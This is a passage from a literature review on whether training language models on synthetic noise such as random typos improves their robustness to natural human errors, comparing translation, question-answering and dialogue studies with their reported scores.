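where *n* is the number of questions in the test, *S<sub>j</sub>* contains the questions that only model *j* failed, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the chance that a new run of the model answers question *i* correctly from the edited passage.

Suppose the first set includes 30 questions, out of 234, that only DistilBERT failed, and that a new run would answer a fifth of those 30 correctly. DistilBERT would then gain six correct answers, the same number it gained from retraining on natural edits. The 30 is invented and the fifth comes from the BERT result above, but neither is unrealistic for the weakest of sixteen models.

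Selection should also lower scores on the original passages, because a failure counted only if the model had answered correctly from the original, and some of those correct answers were lucky. The effect should be largest for weak models, because a weak model is more likely to be the only one that fails. The retraining results fit both predictions. Scores on the original passages fell in ten of twelve cases, and in the first set DistilBERT had both the largest gain on edited passages and the largest loss on original ones.

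This does not prove that selection caused the gains. Noise training often lowers accuracy on clean text anyway, and weak models have more room to improve. DeBERTa-large, one of the strongest encoders, was probably seldom the only model to fail, yet it gave eight more correct answers on the edited passages of the first set. But RoBERTa-large gave seven fewer and BERT-large nine fewer, so a change of eight could easily come from variation between runs.

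Retraining each encoder several times on the unchanged SQuAD data, with new random seeds, would settle much of this. This control would also need repeated clean examples to match the extra training that the noisy examples provided. Wu and colleagues do not report such a control. If the retrained models improved on the edited passages as much as the noise-trained models did, selection would explain the gains. Any further improvement would come from the noise. The selection argument also assumes that the scores before retraining come from the same runs that selected the questions, as they appear to. If they came from fresh runs, most of the bias would already be gone.

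Another solution would be to select the questions with some encoders and retrain different ones. Using the full sets would also avoid the problem, but models lose only about 1% on them, so measuring how much of that loss noise training recovers would take a very large number of questions. Belinkov and Bisk's translation results do not have this bias, because they did not choose test sentences by whether a model had failed on them.

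### Follow-up studies

In a second study, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, the same researchers (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) dropped the search and tested only language models. They tested eight models whose training data are public on edited passages from six benchmarks. They measured how similar in meaning each edited passage was to the version of the article in the model's training data, sorted the passages into ten groups by similarity, and compared the model's accuracy across the groups.

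Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training data. On BoolQ, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered 71.1% of the questions correctly in the most similar group and 12.5% in one of the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline on the four benchmarks where the researchers tested it, so the questions about less similar passages were probably still answerable.

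The 12.5% figure is far below the 50% that guessing would give on yes-or-no questions because Wu and colleagues again selected for failure. They removed every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage, since those do not test reading. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would therefore score close to zero. The rule applied to all ten groups, so it lowers the scores but does not by itself explain why they fall with similarity.

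The follow-up strengthens the evidence that natural edits can hurt language models' performance. However, its groups contain different passages and questions, which may differ in more than their similarity to the training data. The follow-up also does not train models on noise, so it does not show whether synthetic noise would help.

The first study has since appeared in revised form under a new title, *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (2026). In the new abstract, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro write that human performance remains stable on the two challenge sets. They report that adversarial training makes encoders more robust, but do not repeat the earlier abstract's claim about synthetic examples. They also report that language models improve when the prompt includes examples with edited passages, and they still describe a more general defence as an open problem.

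## Does the answer depend on which natural variation is tested?

Researchers describe test material as different as misspelt German verbs and rewritten Wikipedia passages as "natural". If noise training helps only with variation that resembles the training noise, the choice of test could explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

### Competing definitions of natural noise

Belinkov and Bisk call a misspelling natural if a person once made it, even if a program then copied it into a different sentence.

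Ravichander and colleagues followed the same procedure with English misspellings and called the result synthetic, because the errors are removed from the context where people made them. This objection has some force, since many of the French errors are wrong verb endings or homophones, and whether a writer makes such a mistake depends on the rest of the sentence. Belinkov and Bisk's program also picks among a word's recorded errors with equal probability, so a rare error is as likely to appear as a common one. It replaces only single words, although some of its sources record corrections to whole phrases.

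Wu and colleagues call a change natural only if it involves no artificial manipulation. They worry that specially designed changes may never occur in practice, so tests built on them miss the weaknesses that matter. They cite Belinkov and Bisk as using the same definition, but Belinkov and Bisk used a program to insert misspellings into TED talks, which looks like artificial manipulation. The test by Wu and colleagues also involves some manipulation, because a program pairs the new passage with a question that someone wrote for the old one. In the challenge sets, the program could also replace a passage with an older version of it, a change that no editor made in that direction.

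Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, built the kind of collection that Belinkov and Bisk had lacked. They paid professionals to translate Reddit comments between English and French and between English and Japanese, in both directions, with 7,000 to 37,000 sentences per language pair. They describe earlier researchers' test sets as synthetic. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) specifically calls Belinkov and Bisk's data synthetic, and argues that MTNT is more representative because it has fewer systematic misspellings and more variety, such as emojis and profanity.

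Figures from Ravichander and colleagues allow a rough check on whether the lost context makes errors more or less harmful. BERT lost 2.8 points on the retyped questions, but only 51.6% of these differed from the originals, so it lost about 5.5 points on the changed questions. In another test, they inserted misspellings from Wikipedia's list into 2,716 questions, each with at least one commonly misspelt word, and report a loss of 6.1 points. The two kinds of error therefore seem to do similar damage. But the two tests use different questions, and the 6.1-point loss appears to be measured against the clean score on the smaller set of 1,190 questions, so the true loss could be larger.

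The studies also disagree about which mistakes to include, and this probably matters more. Ravichander and colleagues wanted only typing slips. Their typists had the correct question in front of them, so they had little reason to misspell a word out of ignorance. From Wikipedia's list of 4,518 common misspellings, the researchers kept 1,742, discarding those that a typing slip was unlikely to produce and those that sound like the correct word, such as *artical*. After setting aside deliberate spellings such as *thanx* and *sooo*, they counted 124 errors in their sample from Yahoo! Answers and attributed only 31 to typing. Of the other 93, 55 were missing or extra apostrophes.

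Phonetic errors were the largest category in the German sample that Belinkov and Bisk examined, so their test contains many errors of a kind that Ravichander and colleagues tried to exclude. Both teams nevertheless say they measure robustness to natural noise.

The table sorts the main tests by who made the variation, whether it appears in its original text, and whether it is an error.

| Test material | Who made the variation | Does it stand where it arose? | Is it an error? |
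|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt TED talks (Belinkov and Bisk; Karpukhin and colleagues) | Wikipedia authors and language learners | No, a program moved it | Yes |
| Sentences from reverso.net (Náplava and colleagues) | Users of the website | Yes | Mostly |
| Reddit posts (Michel and Neubig) | People posting comments | Yes | Partly, much of it is deliberate |
| Retyped questions (Ravichander and colleagues) | Typists copying a text | Yes | Yes |
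| Spoken questions (Ravichander and colleagues; Sidiropoulos and colleagues) | A speech recogniser listening to people | Yes | Yes |
| Translated questions (Ravichander and colleagues) | Google Translate, working from human translations | Yes | Partly, some are good paraphrases |
| AOL queries (Zhuang and Zuccon) | People using a search engine | Yes | Yes |
| Edited passages (Wu and colleagues) | Wikipedia editors | Yes, but the question belongs to another version | Seldom, many edits are improvements |

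Difficulty can vary a lot even within one row. BERT lost 4.7 points on questions translated from German but 13.6 on questions translated from Thai. Ravichander and colleagues report the effect of noise training only for German, which is also the language their back-translation program goes through. Their small gain on translated questions therefore comes from a favourable case, and the training might have helped less with questions translated from Thai or Arabic.

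### The overlap hypothesis

Noise training may help to the extent that the program generating the noise can produce the errors in the test. This hypothesis would explain many of the results. The 2018 result fits, since about two thirds of the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined were of kinds their programs did not imitate. The tiny gain on retyped questions also fits, because the typo program produced mainly the rarest kind of typing error.

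Karpukhin and colleagues come closest to testing the hypothesis with numbers. They compared the share of human errors that a single-letter edit can produce with the share of the loss recovered, and noted that substitutions in Czech did not fit. The middle column below excludes substitutions for all three languages.

| Language | Overlap, all four edits | Overlap without substitutions | Share of loss recovered |
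|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66% | 49% | 50% |
| French | 36% | 26% | 28% |
| Czech | 55% | 13% | 21% |

When all four edits are counted, the hypothesis wrongly predicts that Czech should benefit more than French. Without substitutions, it predicts the right order, and the overlap and recovery figures nearly match for German and French. One reason to exclude substitutions is that random ones will seldom reproduce the letter confusions that Czech learners make. But this reason came after the results, and three languages are too few to confirm a pattern. Czech also recovered more than its 13% overlap, so either some substitutions helped or the training had a more general effect.

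### Random letter edits and Reddit posts

If overlap matters, training on random letter edits should help little with text that is unusual mostly in ways other than misspelling. Karpukhin and colleagues tested their training method on MTNT without adding noise to the posts. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. They consider both changes minimal and call the result preliminary because they did not try many other kinds of noise.

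They give two reasons why the recipe may not help on Reddit. First, misspellings are not especially common there. The posts differ from edited text more in their new words and names, borrowings from English, loose grammar and emoticons, and deleting a letter from *whale* does not prepare a model for any of these. Second, many of the unusual spellings are far from the standard form. French speakers shorten *catholique* to *catho*, which takes five deletions, while the training program makes at most one edit per word. Even a program that deleted five letters at random would produce *catho* only once in 252 attempts on average, because there are 252 ways to choose five letters out of ten, whereas people always drop the same five. The short form is in effect another word, which the model would learn more easily from examples of *catho* than from random damage to *catholique*.

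Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit anyway. Michel and Neubig estimated, according to Peters and Martins, that 2.18% of the English words in MTNT's English-to-French data are misspelt. On TED talks with similar error rates, Karpukhin and colleagues' noise training changed the score by −0.1 to +1.2 points. So even if the training had suited every misspelling in the Reddit data, a gain of much more than one point would have been surprising. Changes of half a point in either direction are compatible with either good transfer to the misspellings or none. The result does show that the training method has little practical value for this sort of text.

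Another drawback of MTNT, Peters and Martins point out, is that nobody has made a cleaned version of its posts, so there is no way to tell how many points a model loses to noise and how many to unfamiliar topics and style. We therefore can't calculate the share of loss recovered, the measure that makes the other translation studies comparable.

### Imitating social media text

In *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues tried to imitate Reddit posts instead of typos. They first trained their basic model, a subword LSTM, to translate French into English using 1.9 million sentence pairs from European Parliament proceedings. They then trained it further on 100,000 sentences from the same proceedings, made noisy in one of two ways.

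The first method uses rules. For each word, the program adds or drops a letter with a probability of 4%, to imitate spelling errors. It inserts a common function word with a probability of 1.5%, to imitate bad grammar, an expletive with a probability of 0.7%, and an emoticon with a probability of 0.2%. Vaibhav and colleagues based these choices on the kinds of noise that Michel and Neubig had found in MTNT. Ordinary noise training changes only the input, but this program also alters the English output, for example by adding the translation of the expletive, so the model also learned to produce some noise.

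The second method is back-translation. Vaibhav and colleagues trained one model from French to English and another from English to French, both on TED talks and MTNT. They used these models to translate the French parliamentary sentences into English and back, which produced altered French. In the labelled version, they tagged each training sentence with the name of the collection it came from. When they generated the noisy text, they attached the MTNT tag to each parliamentary sentence, which steered the models towards the style of Reddit.

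The table gives BLEU scores on MTNT's test set. The last two columns give the scores after the model was trained further on about 10,000 or 20,000 real Reddit sentences.

| Continued training | No Reddit posts | Then 10,000 | Then 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.42 | 22.49 | 23.74 |
| Clean TED talks | 10.92 | | 24.10 |
| Rule-based noise | 13.53 | 22.67 | 25.05 |
| Back-translation without labels | 18.71 | 22.75 | 24.84 |
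| Back-translation with labels | 20.49 | 23.89 | 25.75 |

Much of the rise from 14.42 to 20.49 that Vaibhav and colleagues emphasise may be domain adaptation, meaning that the translation model learned the topics and style of the test. They attribute the rise to the quality of the noise, because the translation model had not trained on Reddit posts. But the two models that generated the noise had, so Reddit's vocabulary and phrasing could reach the translation model through the altered French.

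Comparing the two versions of back-translation supports this reading. Both contain translation errors, but the labelled version, which mainly adds more of Reddit's style, scored 1.8 points higher. The rule-based noise, which used no Reddit text, made the model slightly worse on its own (13.53 against 14.42), although its spelling errors were the two kinds that had helped most with misspelt German in the 2019 ablation. Training on 20,000 real posts raised the score by 9.3 points, more than any of the synthetic noise did.

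One sample translation shows what such adaptation involves. A user complains about a phone with a USB-C port. The basic model translated this as a phone "in the factory", perhaps because *usb* looks like the start of *usine*, the French word for factory. The model trained on labelled back-translations made the same mistake. Only models trained on real posts wrote something close to "USB-C". Parliamentary debates hardly prepare a model for this technical term, and training on spelling noise would not help.

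Synthetic noise may still help after the model has been trained on real posts. With 20,000 posts, rule-based noise added 1.3 points and labelled back-translation added 2.0. Part of these gains may come from the additional training, since an extra round on clean TED talks added 0.4 points. A better control would have been an extra round on the same 100,000 parliamentary sentences without noise, but Vaibhav and colleagues do not report one. With 10,000 posts, rule-based noise added only 0.2 points, while labelled back-translation still added 1.4.

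The two results on MTNT therefore do not contradict each other. Training on random letter edits could help only a little because MTNT contains few misspellings, and the model that imitated Reddit gained mostly from learning what Reddit posts look like. Peters and Martins found that adaptation mattered for newer models too. Further training on MTNT brought NLLB, a multilingual translation model, roughly level with Tower, an otherwise stronger language model specialised in translation.

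### Noise modelled on human errors

If robustness depends on how much synthetic errors overlap with natural ones, programs should make their errors as human as possible. Náplava and colleagues base their synthetic errors on how often each type of error occurs in the hand-corrected texts of a particular group of writers, such as Czech schoolchildren or people learning German. The types include wrong letters, accents and endings, misspellings that produce another real word (*brake* for *break*), and swaps of common phrases (*many* for *a lot of*).

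The program then introduces errors at these rates. It also copies how unevenly writers spread their errors, so some sentences get many and others few. To keep the test fair, Náplava and colleagues estimated the rates for training noise and test noise from separate texts.

Training on this kind of noise recovered about half of the points the translation model lost to the mistakes of reverso.net users. But another finding by Náplava and colleagues suggests that matching the mix of human errors may matter less than expected. When they corrupted test texts at the same overall rate using different groups' error profiles, the models lost about the same amount of performance. They conclude that the amount of noise in a text matters far more than the mix of errors. This doesn't refute the overlap hypothesis, because it concerns how noise harms a model's performance, not what the model learns from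 noisy training data.

Wrong capitals do particular harm when a model has to find names in a text. Many Czechs leave out all accents when they write informally, and removing them lowered translation scores by about 10 BLEU points. Random letter edits would almost never remove every accent from a sentence, but one line of code can. When variation is this regular, synthetic noise can match human behaviour almost perfectly without any statistics.

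People also alter spellings on purpose, for example to avoid censorship. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) collects such spellings from online texts and inserts them into other texts with a program called ANTHRO. The paper reports that a BERT classifier trained on the altered texts handled noisy human writing better than Perspective API, a widely used service for detecting toxic comments. But the two systems probably differ in much more than their training noise, so this comparison can't show whether random letter edits would have worked as well.

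Two experiments compare training on human and random changes more directly, and the human changes did not work better in either. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained a model on some of the recorded misspellings and tested it on the rest, it did about as well as a model trained without noise. Wu and colleagues found that training on synthetic noise sometimes improved results on human-edited passages more than training on other human edits did. Both comparisons have weaknesses. The recorded misspellings included only a few variants of each word, whereas random edits can produce dozens. Wu and colleagues tried synthetic noise thirteen times and human edits only once, so synthetic noise had more chances to come out ahead. A fair comparison would train the same model once on realistic noise and once on random noise, with the same amount of noise and the same number of different errors each time,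 and test it on text by writers whose errors weren't used in training.

### Results that overlap does not explain

Training on the recorded misspellings failed even though they came from the same sources as the errors in the test, which is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis. Apparently the training noise also has to be varied.

Every type of error in the misspelt AOL queries also occurred in Zhuang and Zuccon's training noise, yet the BERT retriever recovered a smaller share of its lost performance on these queries than on synthetic typos. Counting types treats a misspelling that the program rarely produces the same as one it produces often. A better measure would weight each error in the test by how often it, or something very close to it, appeared in training. The two tests also use different queries, which may account for part of the difference in recovery.

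Other results show gains where the training noise and the natural variation barely overlap. In the most striking case, letter-level noise seemed to help with Wikipedia edits, in which people rewrite sentences and add facts. However, Wu and colleagues measured this on questions that models had previously failed, so some or all of the gain may be regression to the mean. Speech noise also helped with retyped questions, but the gain is small enough to be chance, and the speech noise contained misspellings, so the two may overlap after all.

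Training the passage retriever of Sidiropoulos and colleagues on typos improved its performance on human speech about three fifths as much as training it on synthesised speech did. Speech recognisers mostly replace words with other words, which random letter edits seldom do, so the training seems to have taught the retriever something more general than how to handle typos, perhaps to rely less on any single word of the question. But when Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT on typos, its score on spoken questions fell by about one point. Their typo program only replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, while the retriever's typos were more varied, so the results could differ because of the noise, the model or the task.

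## Does the answer depend on the model or the task?

The translation and question-answering studies differ in both their models and their tasks. Belinkov and Bisk trained their translation systems from scratch on TED talks, which contain few misspellings, as did Karpukhin and colleagues. The question-answering studies mostly used pre-trained encoders such as BERT, which had probably already been trained on text with some errors. A translation system also has to render every word, while a question-answering system can ignore a misspelt word that has no bearing on the answer.

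These two differences could explain why later results look better than those from 2018, and they affect how far the older results apply to current models. They can't explain why the 2018 and 2019 studies disagree, because both studies trained translation models from scratch.

### What each explanation predicts

Pre-training could help in two ways. First, a model that has often seen *recieve* in ordinary sentences may already treat it much like *receive*. Misspellings should then hurt its performance less, which also leaves less for noise training to recover. Second, a little training on synthetic noise may be enough to make the model use what it already knows about misspellings in a new task, even for human errors that the noise-generating program never produces. If this explanation is right, pre-trained models should lose less performance to misspellings, and noise training should recover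 a larger share of that loss.

This assumes that the general text contains enough errors for a model to learn from. The assumption is doubtful for BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, but more plausible for newer models trained on web pages.

The task explanation depends on how many words the output needs. If noise damages each word independently with probability *p*, and the output depends on *k* words, the chance that all of them survive is

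$$P(\text{all intact}) = (1-p)^k$$

The same noise should do less harm in question answering than in translation, because a translation model needs every word of a sentence, while a question-answering model may need only two. If a tenth of words are damaged at random, a twenty-word sentence has all its words intact only 12% of the time, but any two given words are both intact 81% of the time.

Noise training may also teach the two models different things. A question answering model can learn to rely less on any single word, which helps against every kind of noise. A translation model has to identify the intended word, and learning to undo swapped letters does not help with a wrong verb ending. If so, training on synthetic noise should carry over to human errors more easily in question answering than in translation.

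The main studies change the model and the task together:

| | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Belinkov and Bisk; Karpukhin and colleagues | |
| Question answering | | Ravichander and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |

Comparing the two filled cells cannot show whether the model or the task explains the conflicting results. Peskov and colleagues trained a question-answering model from scratch, but they did not test how a version trained on clean data handled their spoken questions.

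### Noise training of large translation systems

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, gave four translation systems further training on European Parliament speeches. One of them, OPUS-MT, is a family of small models that each handle one language pair. The other three, mBART, M2M100 and NLLB, handle between 50 and more than 200 languages.

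A program put one grammatical error into each sentence where it could: a wrong article, a wrong preposition, or a noun switched between singular and plural. Issam and colleagues trained one copy of each system on the noisy sentences and another on the clean versions of the same sentences. This control separates the effect of the noise from the effect of more training on similar text.

The table shows how many points the errors took off the COMET score for translation from English to Spanish. COMET is a neural network that scores a translation by comparing it with the source and a human reference, and its scores agree with human judgements better than BLEU scores do.

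| System | Error | No further training | Clean training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | Article | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| | Preposition | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| M2M100 | Article | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| | Preposition | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| mBART | Article | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| | Preposition | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| NLLB | Article | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| | Preposition | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

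Compared with training on clean text, training on noisy text recovered at least 93% of the performance lost to wrong articles and 52 to 74% of that lost to wrong prepositions. It barely lowered performance on clean text.

M2M100's score on sentences with wrong articles rose from 74.84 to 77.54 after training on parliamentary speeches with added noise, but a control copy trained on clean speeches reached 76.40. More than half of the gain therefore came from training on the speeches, not from the noise.

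The results give little support to the pre-training explanation, because OPUS-MT benefited about as much as the large systems. The models were also tested on the same kind of noise they were trained on, a condition in which even Belinkov and Bisk's models did well, so the results don't show whether the benefit extends to human errors.

Evidence from inside the models gives the pre-training explanation more support. Issam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, to tell whether a word was ungrammatical. They also measured the distance between the representations of the wrong word and the correct one. In most cases this distance shrank from layer to layer even without noise training, and noise training reduced it to almost zero. But at its best layer, the classifier generally did no better after noise training than before.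 Issam and colleagues conclude that noise training mostly helps the model make better use of what it already knows. The pre-training explanation assumes the same, but any translation model needs to know about articles and prepositions, whether or not it has seen errors.

### Adding errors to the pre-training text

If exposure to errors in general text protects a model, adding more errors should help. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) tested this in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*. They continued BERT's pre-training for 9,500 steps on books and Wikipedia with synthetic misspellings at a rate of 5%, then trained it on clean requests to a dialogue system. They compared it with a BERT that was trained on synthetic misspellings only in the dialogue requests.

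The task was slot labelling, in which the model marks the words that give details such as a city or an artist. The F1 scores are for two sets of requests, ATIS (air travel) and Snips (a voice assistant), with human misspellings inserted by a program:

| Training | ATIS | Snips |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Misspellings in pre-training only | 86.8 | 91.9 |
| Misspellings in task training only | 94.3 | 95.3 |

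Adding noise to task training made a large difference, but adding it to pre-training made almost none. This counts against the idea that a model becomes robust just by seeing misspellings. The evidence is limited, however, because the noisy pre-training was only a short extra round at the end, which may teach a model much less than training on errors throughout.

### Bytes and subwords

Models can also differ in the units they read. In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) compared mT5, a pre-trained model that reads subwords, with ByT5, a version that reads bytes (one per letter in English). Both have the same number of parameters and were pre-trained on the same collection of web text, but ByT5 used about a quarter as much of it.

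One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models learned it from English examples and had to apply it in other languages. Xue and colleagues added noise either to the test only or to both training and test. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with clean training and testing:

| Noise | mT5, test only | mT5, training and test | ByT5, test only | ByT5, training and test |
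|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the letters missing | −18.3 | −10.2 | −11.4 | −8.2 |
| Repeated letters | −12.3 | −8.5 | −5.9 | −4.1 |
| All capitals | −8.1 | −7.0 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Random capitals | −19.2 | −25.7 | −5.9 | −1.5 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | −34.4 | −32.0 | −24.4 | −8.7 |

ByT5 lost less performance than mT5 in every comparison, but which model benefited more from noise training depended on the type of noise. With missing letters, noise training recovered 44% of mT5's loss and only 28% of ByT5's. With random capitals, it recovered three quarters of ByT5's loss but made mT5 worse.

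Tokenization probably explains this. Writing *wHaLe* for *whale* changes two of the bytes that ByT5 reads, and each capital always replaces the same lowercase letter, so the model can learn the correspondence. For mT5, each pattern of capitals may split the word into a different set of fragments, most of them rare, which would leave fewer regularities for the model to learn from noise training.

*MANTa* (2022) reports a similar contrast in English, with 5, 10 or 15% of the bytes in a text corrupted. When only the test data was noisy, subword and byte-level models performed similarly, unlike in the experiment by Xue and colleagues. But after training on noisy text, ByT5 adapted well at every noise level, while the subword model T5 quickly got worse as the noise increased.

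Belinkov and Bisk's experiments with character-based translation models showed that small units do not guarantee robustness. Neither comparison of noise training uses human errors, but Xue and colleagues tested ByT5 and mT5 on questions about real tweets. ByT5 scored 11.3 points higher at the smallest model size and 1.2 points higher at the largest. However, it was also better at summarising news articles, so its advantage on tweets may not be due to their messy spelling. ByT5 took 6 to 10 times as long as mT5 to process the sentence pairs in the inference task.

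### One kind of noise in several tasks

To isolate the task, we need the same model and the same noise. Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Text Data*, replaced a fixed share of the letters with neighbours on the keyboard, in both training and test data. These are BERT's scores with a tenth of the letters replaced:

| Task | Clean | Noisy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) | 0.938 | 0.882 | 6% |
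| Judging whether a short text is positive (SST-2) | 0.918 | 0.847 | 8% |
| Finding names | 94.5 | 85.0 | 10% |
| Question answering | 71.8 | 55.2 | 23% |
| Judging how similar two sentences are | 0.896 | 0.624 | 30% |

Scores fell more than twice as much on question answering as on finding names, even though finding names requires a label for every word. One reason may be the amount of noise. With a tenth of the letters wrong, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error, so the model has fewer intact words to rely on. The scales also differ. Guessing gets about half of the film reviews right, so the losses in the first two rows look smaller than they are.

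These losses remained after the models had trained on the same noise. Bagla and colleagues did not test models trained only on clean text against noisy text, so their results do not show how much performance the noise training recovered in each task.

The model mattered too. With the same amount of noise, RoBERTa's performance fell less than BERT's in all five tests, for example by 17% instead of 23% in question answering. RoBERTa has much the same architecture but was trained on about ten times as much text, which fits the pre-training explanation. But it also uses a different tokenizer, and Bagla and colleagues do not identify the cause.

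Náplava and colleagues also applied their realistic noise to several other tasks. The most sensitive was lemmatisation, which means producing the dictionary form of each word. The system made about twenty times as many mistakes on text with the errors of Czech learners as on clean text. This fits the task explanation, since one wrong letter in the output counts as a mistake. Labelling parts of speech was affected least, but the number of mistakes still rose eightfold.

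In translation, noise training worked better than correcting the text first, even though translation was not the most forgiving task. Correction worked better in grammatical analysis and finding names. Náplava and colleagues had expected this because the translation model was larger and had far more training data, so it could learn to cope with errors and translate at the same time. The amount of data may therefore explain differences that look like effects of the task.

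### Two tasks in one dialogue system

Krone and colleagues provide the closest comparison of two tasks, because a single BERT performs both at once. Besides labelling slots, it classifies the intent of the whole request, for example whether the user wants a flight or a fare. They report that adding synthetic noise to the training data improved intent accuracy on noisy requests by 11.5% and slot labelling by 17.3% on average. Both are averages of percentage-point gains over six kinds of noise and two datasets:

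| Noise in the test | Who made it | Intent, ATIS | Intent, Snips | Slots, ATIS | Slots, Snips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | A program | +25.0 | +75.5 | +78.7 | +85.0 |
| Misspellings | People, inserted by a program | +0.5 | +0.1 | +7.3 | +4.1 |
| Abbreviations | People | +2.4 | +1.4 | +13.2 | +9.6 |
| Other word forms | People | −1.2 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Synonyms | People | +32.8 | +0.4 | +3.6 | +1.6 |
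| Paraphrases | People | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The averages provide little evidence about natural noise. Requests written entirely in capitals account for 73% of the first average and 79% of the second, and a program capitalized the text for both training and testing. Without these requests, the averages fall to 3.8 and 4.4 points. Paid workers wrote the abbreviations, word forms, synonyms and paraphrases on instruction, so even these are not quite what users would type unprompted.

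The misspellings hurt slot labelling more than intent classification. In the model trained on clean text, they lowered intent accuracy by 1.5 points on ATIS and 0.3 on Snips, and slot-labelling scores by 8.6 and 5.1 points. The model, sentences and errors were the same, so the difference must come from the task and how it is scored. A request to book a flight is easy to recognise even if several words are misspelt, but the slot labeller has to classify each of those words.

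Noise training then recovered 85% of the slot-labelling loss on ATIS and 80% on Snips, more than in any of the translation experiments with human errors. So the task explanation fits the initial damage, but it wrongly implies that noise training can't do much when the task depends on every word. Slot labelling may still be easier than translation in that the model only needs to label *Bostn* as a city, not identify which city it is.

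In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) trained models on each kind of noise and tested them on all the others. On ATIS, training on misspellings raised slot F1 from 78.0 to 87.8 on abbreviations and from 22.7 to 50.1 on all capitals. In Belinkov and Bisk's results, by contrast, models mostly learned to handle only the noise they had trained on.

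The tokenizer may again be the reason. Krone and colleagues note that BERT's tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar capitalised word such as *WOULD* into *W*, *O*, *U* and *LD*. The tokenizer also breaks misspellings and abbreviations into small pieces. Training on any one of these kinds of noise could therefore teach the model to read words in pieces, which would help with the others.

The intent results for ATIS should be read with more caution. The two papers describe test sets of the same size and use the same kind of model, but the model trained on clean data scored 57.6% on synonyms in the first paper and 76.8% in the second. On paraphrases, it scored 90.9% in the first and 77.8% in the second. If two sets of training runs can differ this much, much of the 32.8-point gain on synonyms may be due to a low starting score.

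### Neither factor sorts the results

Taken together, the experiments with human errors do not line up by model or by task:

| Task | Model | Human errors in the test | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from German, French and Czech (Karpukhin and colleagues) | From scratch | Re-inserted misspellings | 50%, 28%, 21% |
| Translation from Czech (Náplava and colleagues) | From scratch | Website users' mistakes | 49% |
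| Question answering (Ravichander and colleagues) | BERT | Typing errors | 13% |
| Finding passages (Zhuang and Zuccon) | BERT | Misspelt search queries | 28% |
| Slot labelling (Krone and colleagues) | BERT | Re-inserted misspellings | 85%, 80% |

BERT has both the highest and the lowest figures, perhaps partly because the training noise differed. Ravichander and colleagues trained on neighbouring-key errors, which people seldom make, whereas Krone and colleagues used a program whose error probabilities came from real misspellings. The tests differ in too many other ways to prove that the noise caused the gap, but training noise seems to predict the results better than pre-training does.

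### How robust newer models are without noise training

Peters and Martins measured the robustness of four kinds of translation model that had received no special training against noise, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell for GPT-3.5. The others were OPUS, NLLB with 3.3 billion parameters and Tower with 7 billion. They put a single typing error into 10 to 100% of the words and fitted a straight line to the loss:

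$$\text{COMET}(p) - \text{COMET}(0) \approx s\,p$$

Here *p* is the share of words with an error, and the slope *s* is roughly what the model would lose if every word had one. These are the results from English to French:

| Model | Clean score | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
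| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

OPUS and GPT-3.5 perform almost equally well on clean text, but OPUS lost about sixteen times as much quality when letters were swapped. GPT-3.5 was more robust even though no one trained it for robustness.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Size and the number of languages are not enough to explain it, because M2M100, with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS, while NLLB, with 1.3 billion, held up well. General pre-training does not seem to be necessary, since Peters and Martins describe NLLB as trained, like OPUS, on translated text. They say further work is needed to find the cause.

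The improvement extends to real user text but is smaller there. Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly from Twitter, paired with hand-cleaned versions. The posts have no reference translations, so a second network estimated the quality of each translation by comparing it with the cleaned post. The loss in quality is the difference between the scores for translating the cleaned post and the original one.

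In the English posts, 6.9% of the words are non-standard. Multiplying this by the slopes for neighbouring-key errors gives a rough forecast of the loss in translation into German:

| Model | Forecast from synthetic typos | Estimated loss on real posts |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| NLLB | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

GPT-3.5 lost about twice as much on real posts as its results on synthetic typos would suggest, though this forecast is crude because the two columns use different texts and different scoring networks. Its advantage over OPUS shrank from ninefold to sixfold. A likely reason is that many non-standard words in social media posts are abbreviations and slang, which are harder to recover than a single wrong letter.

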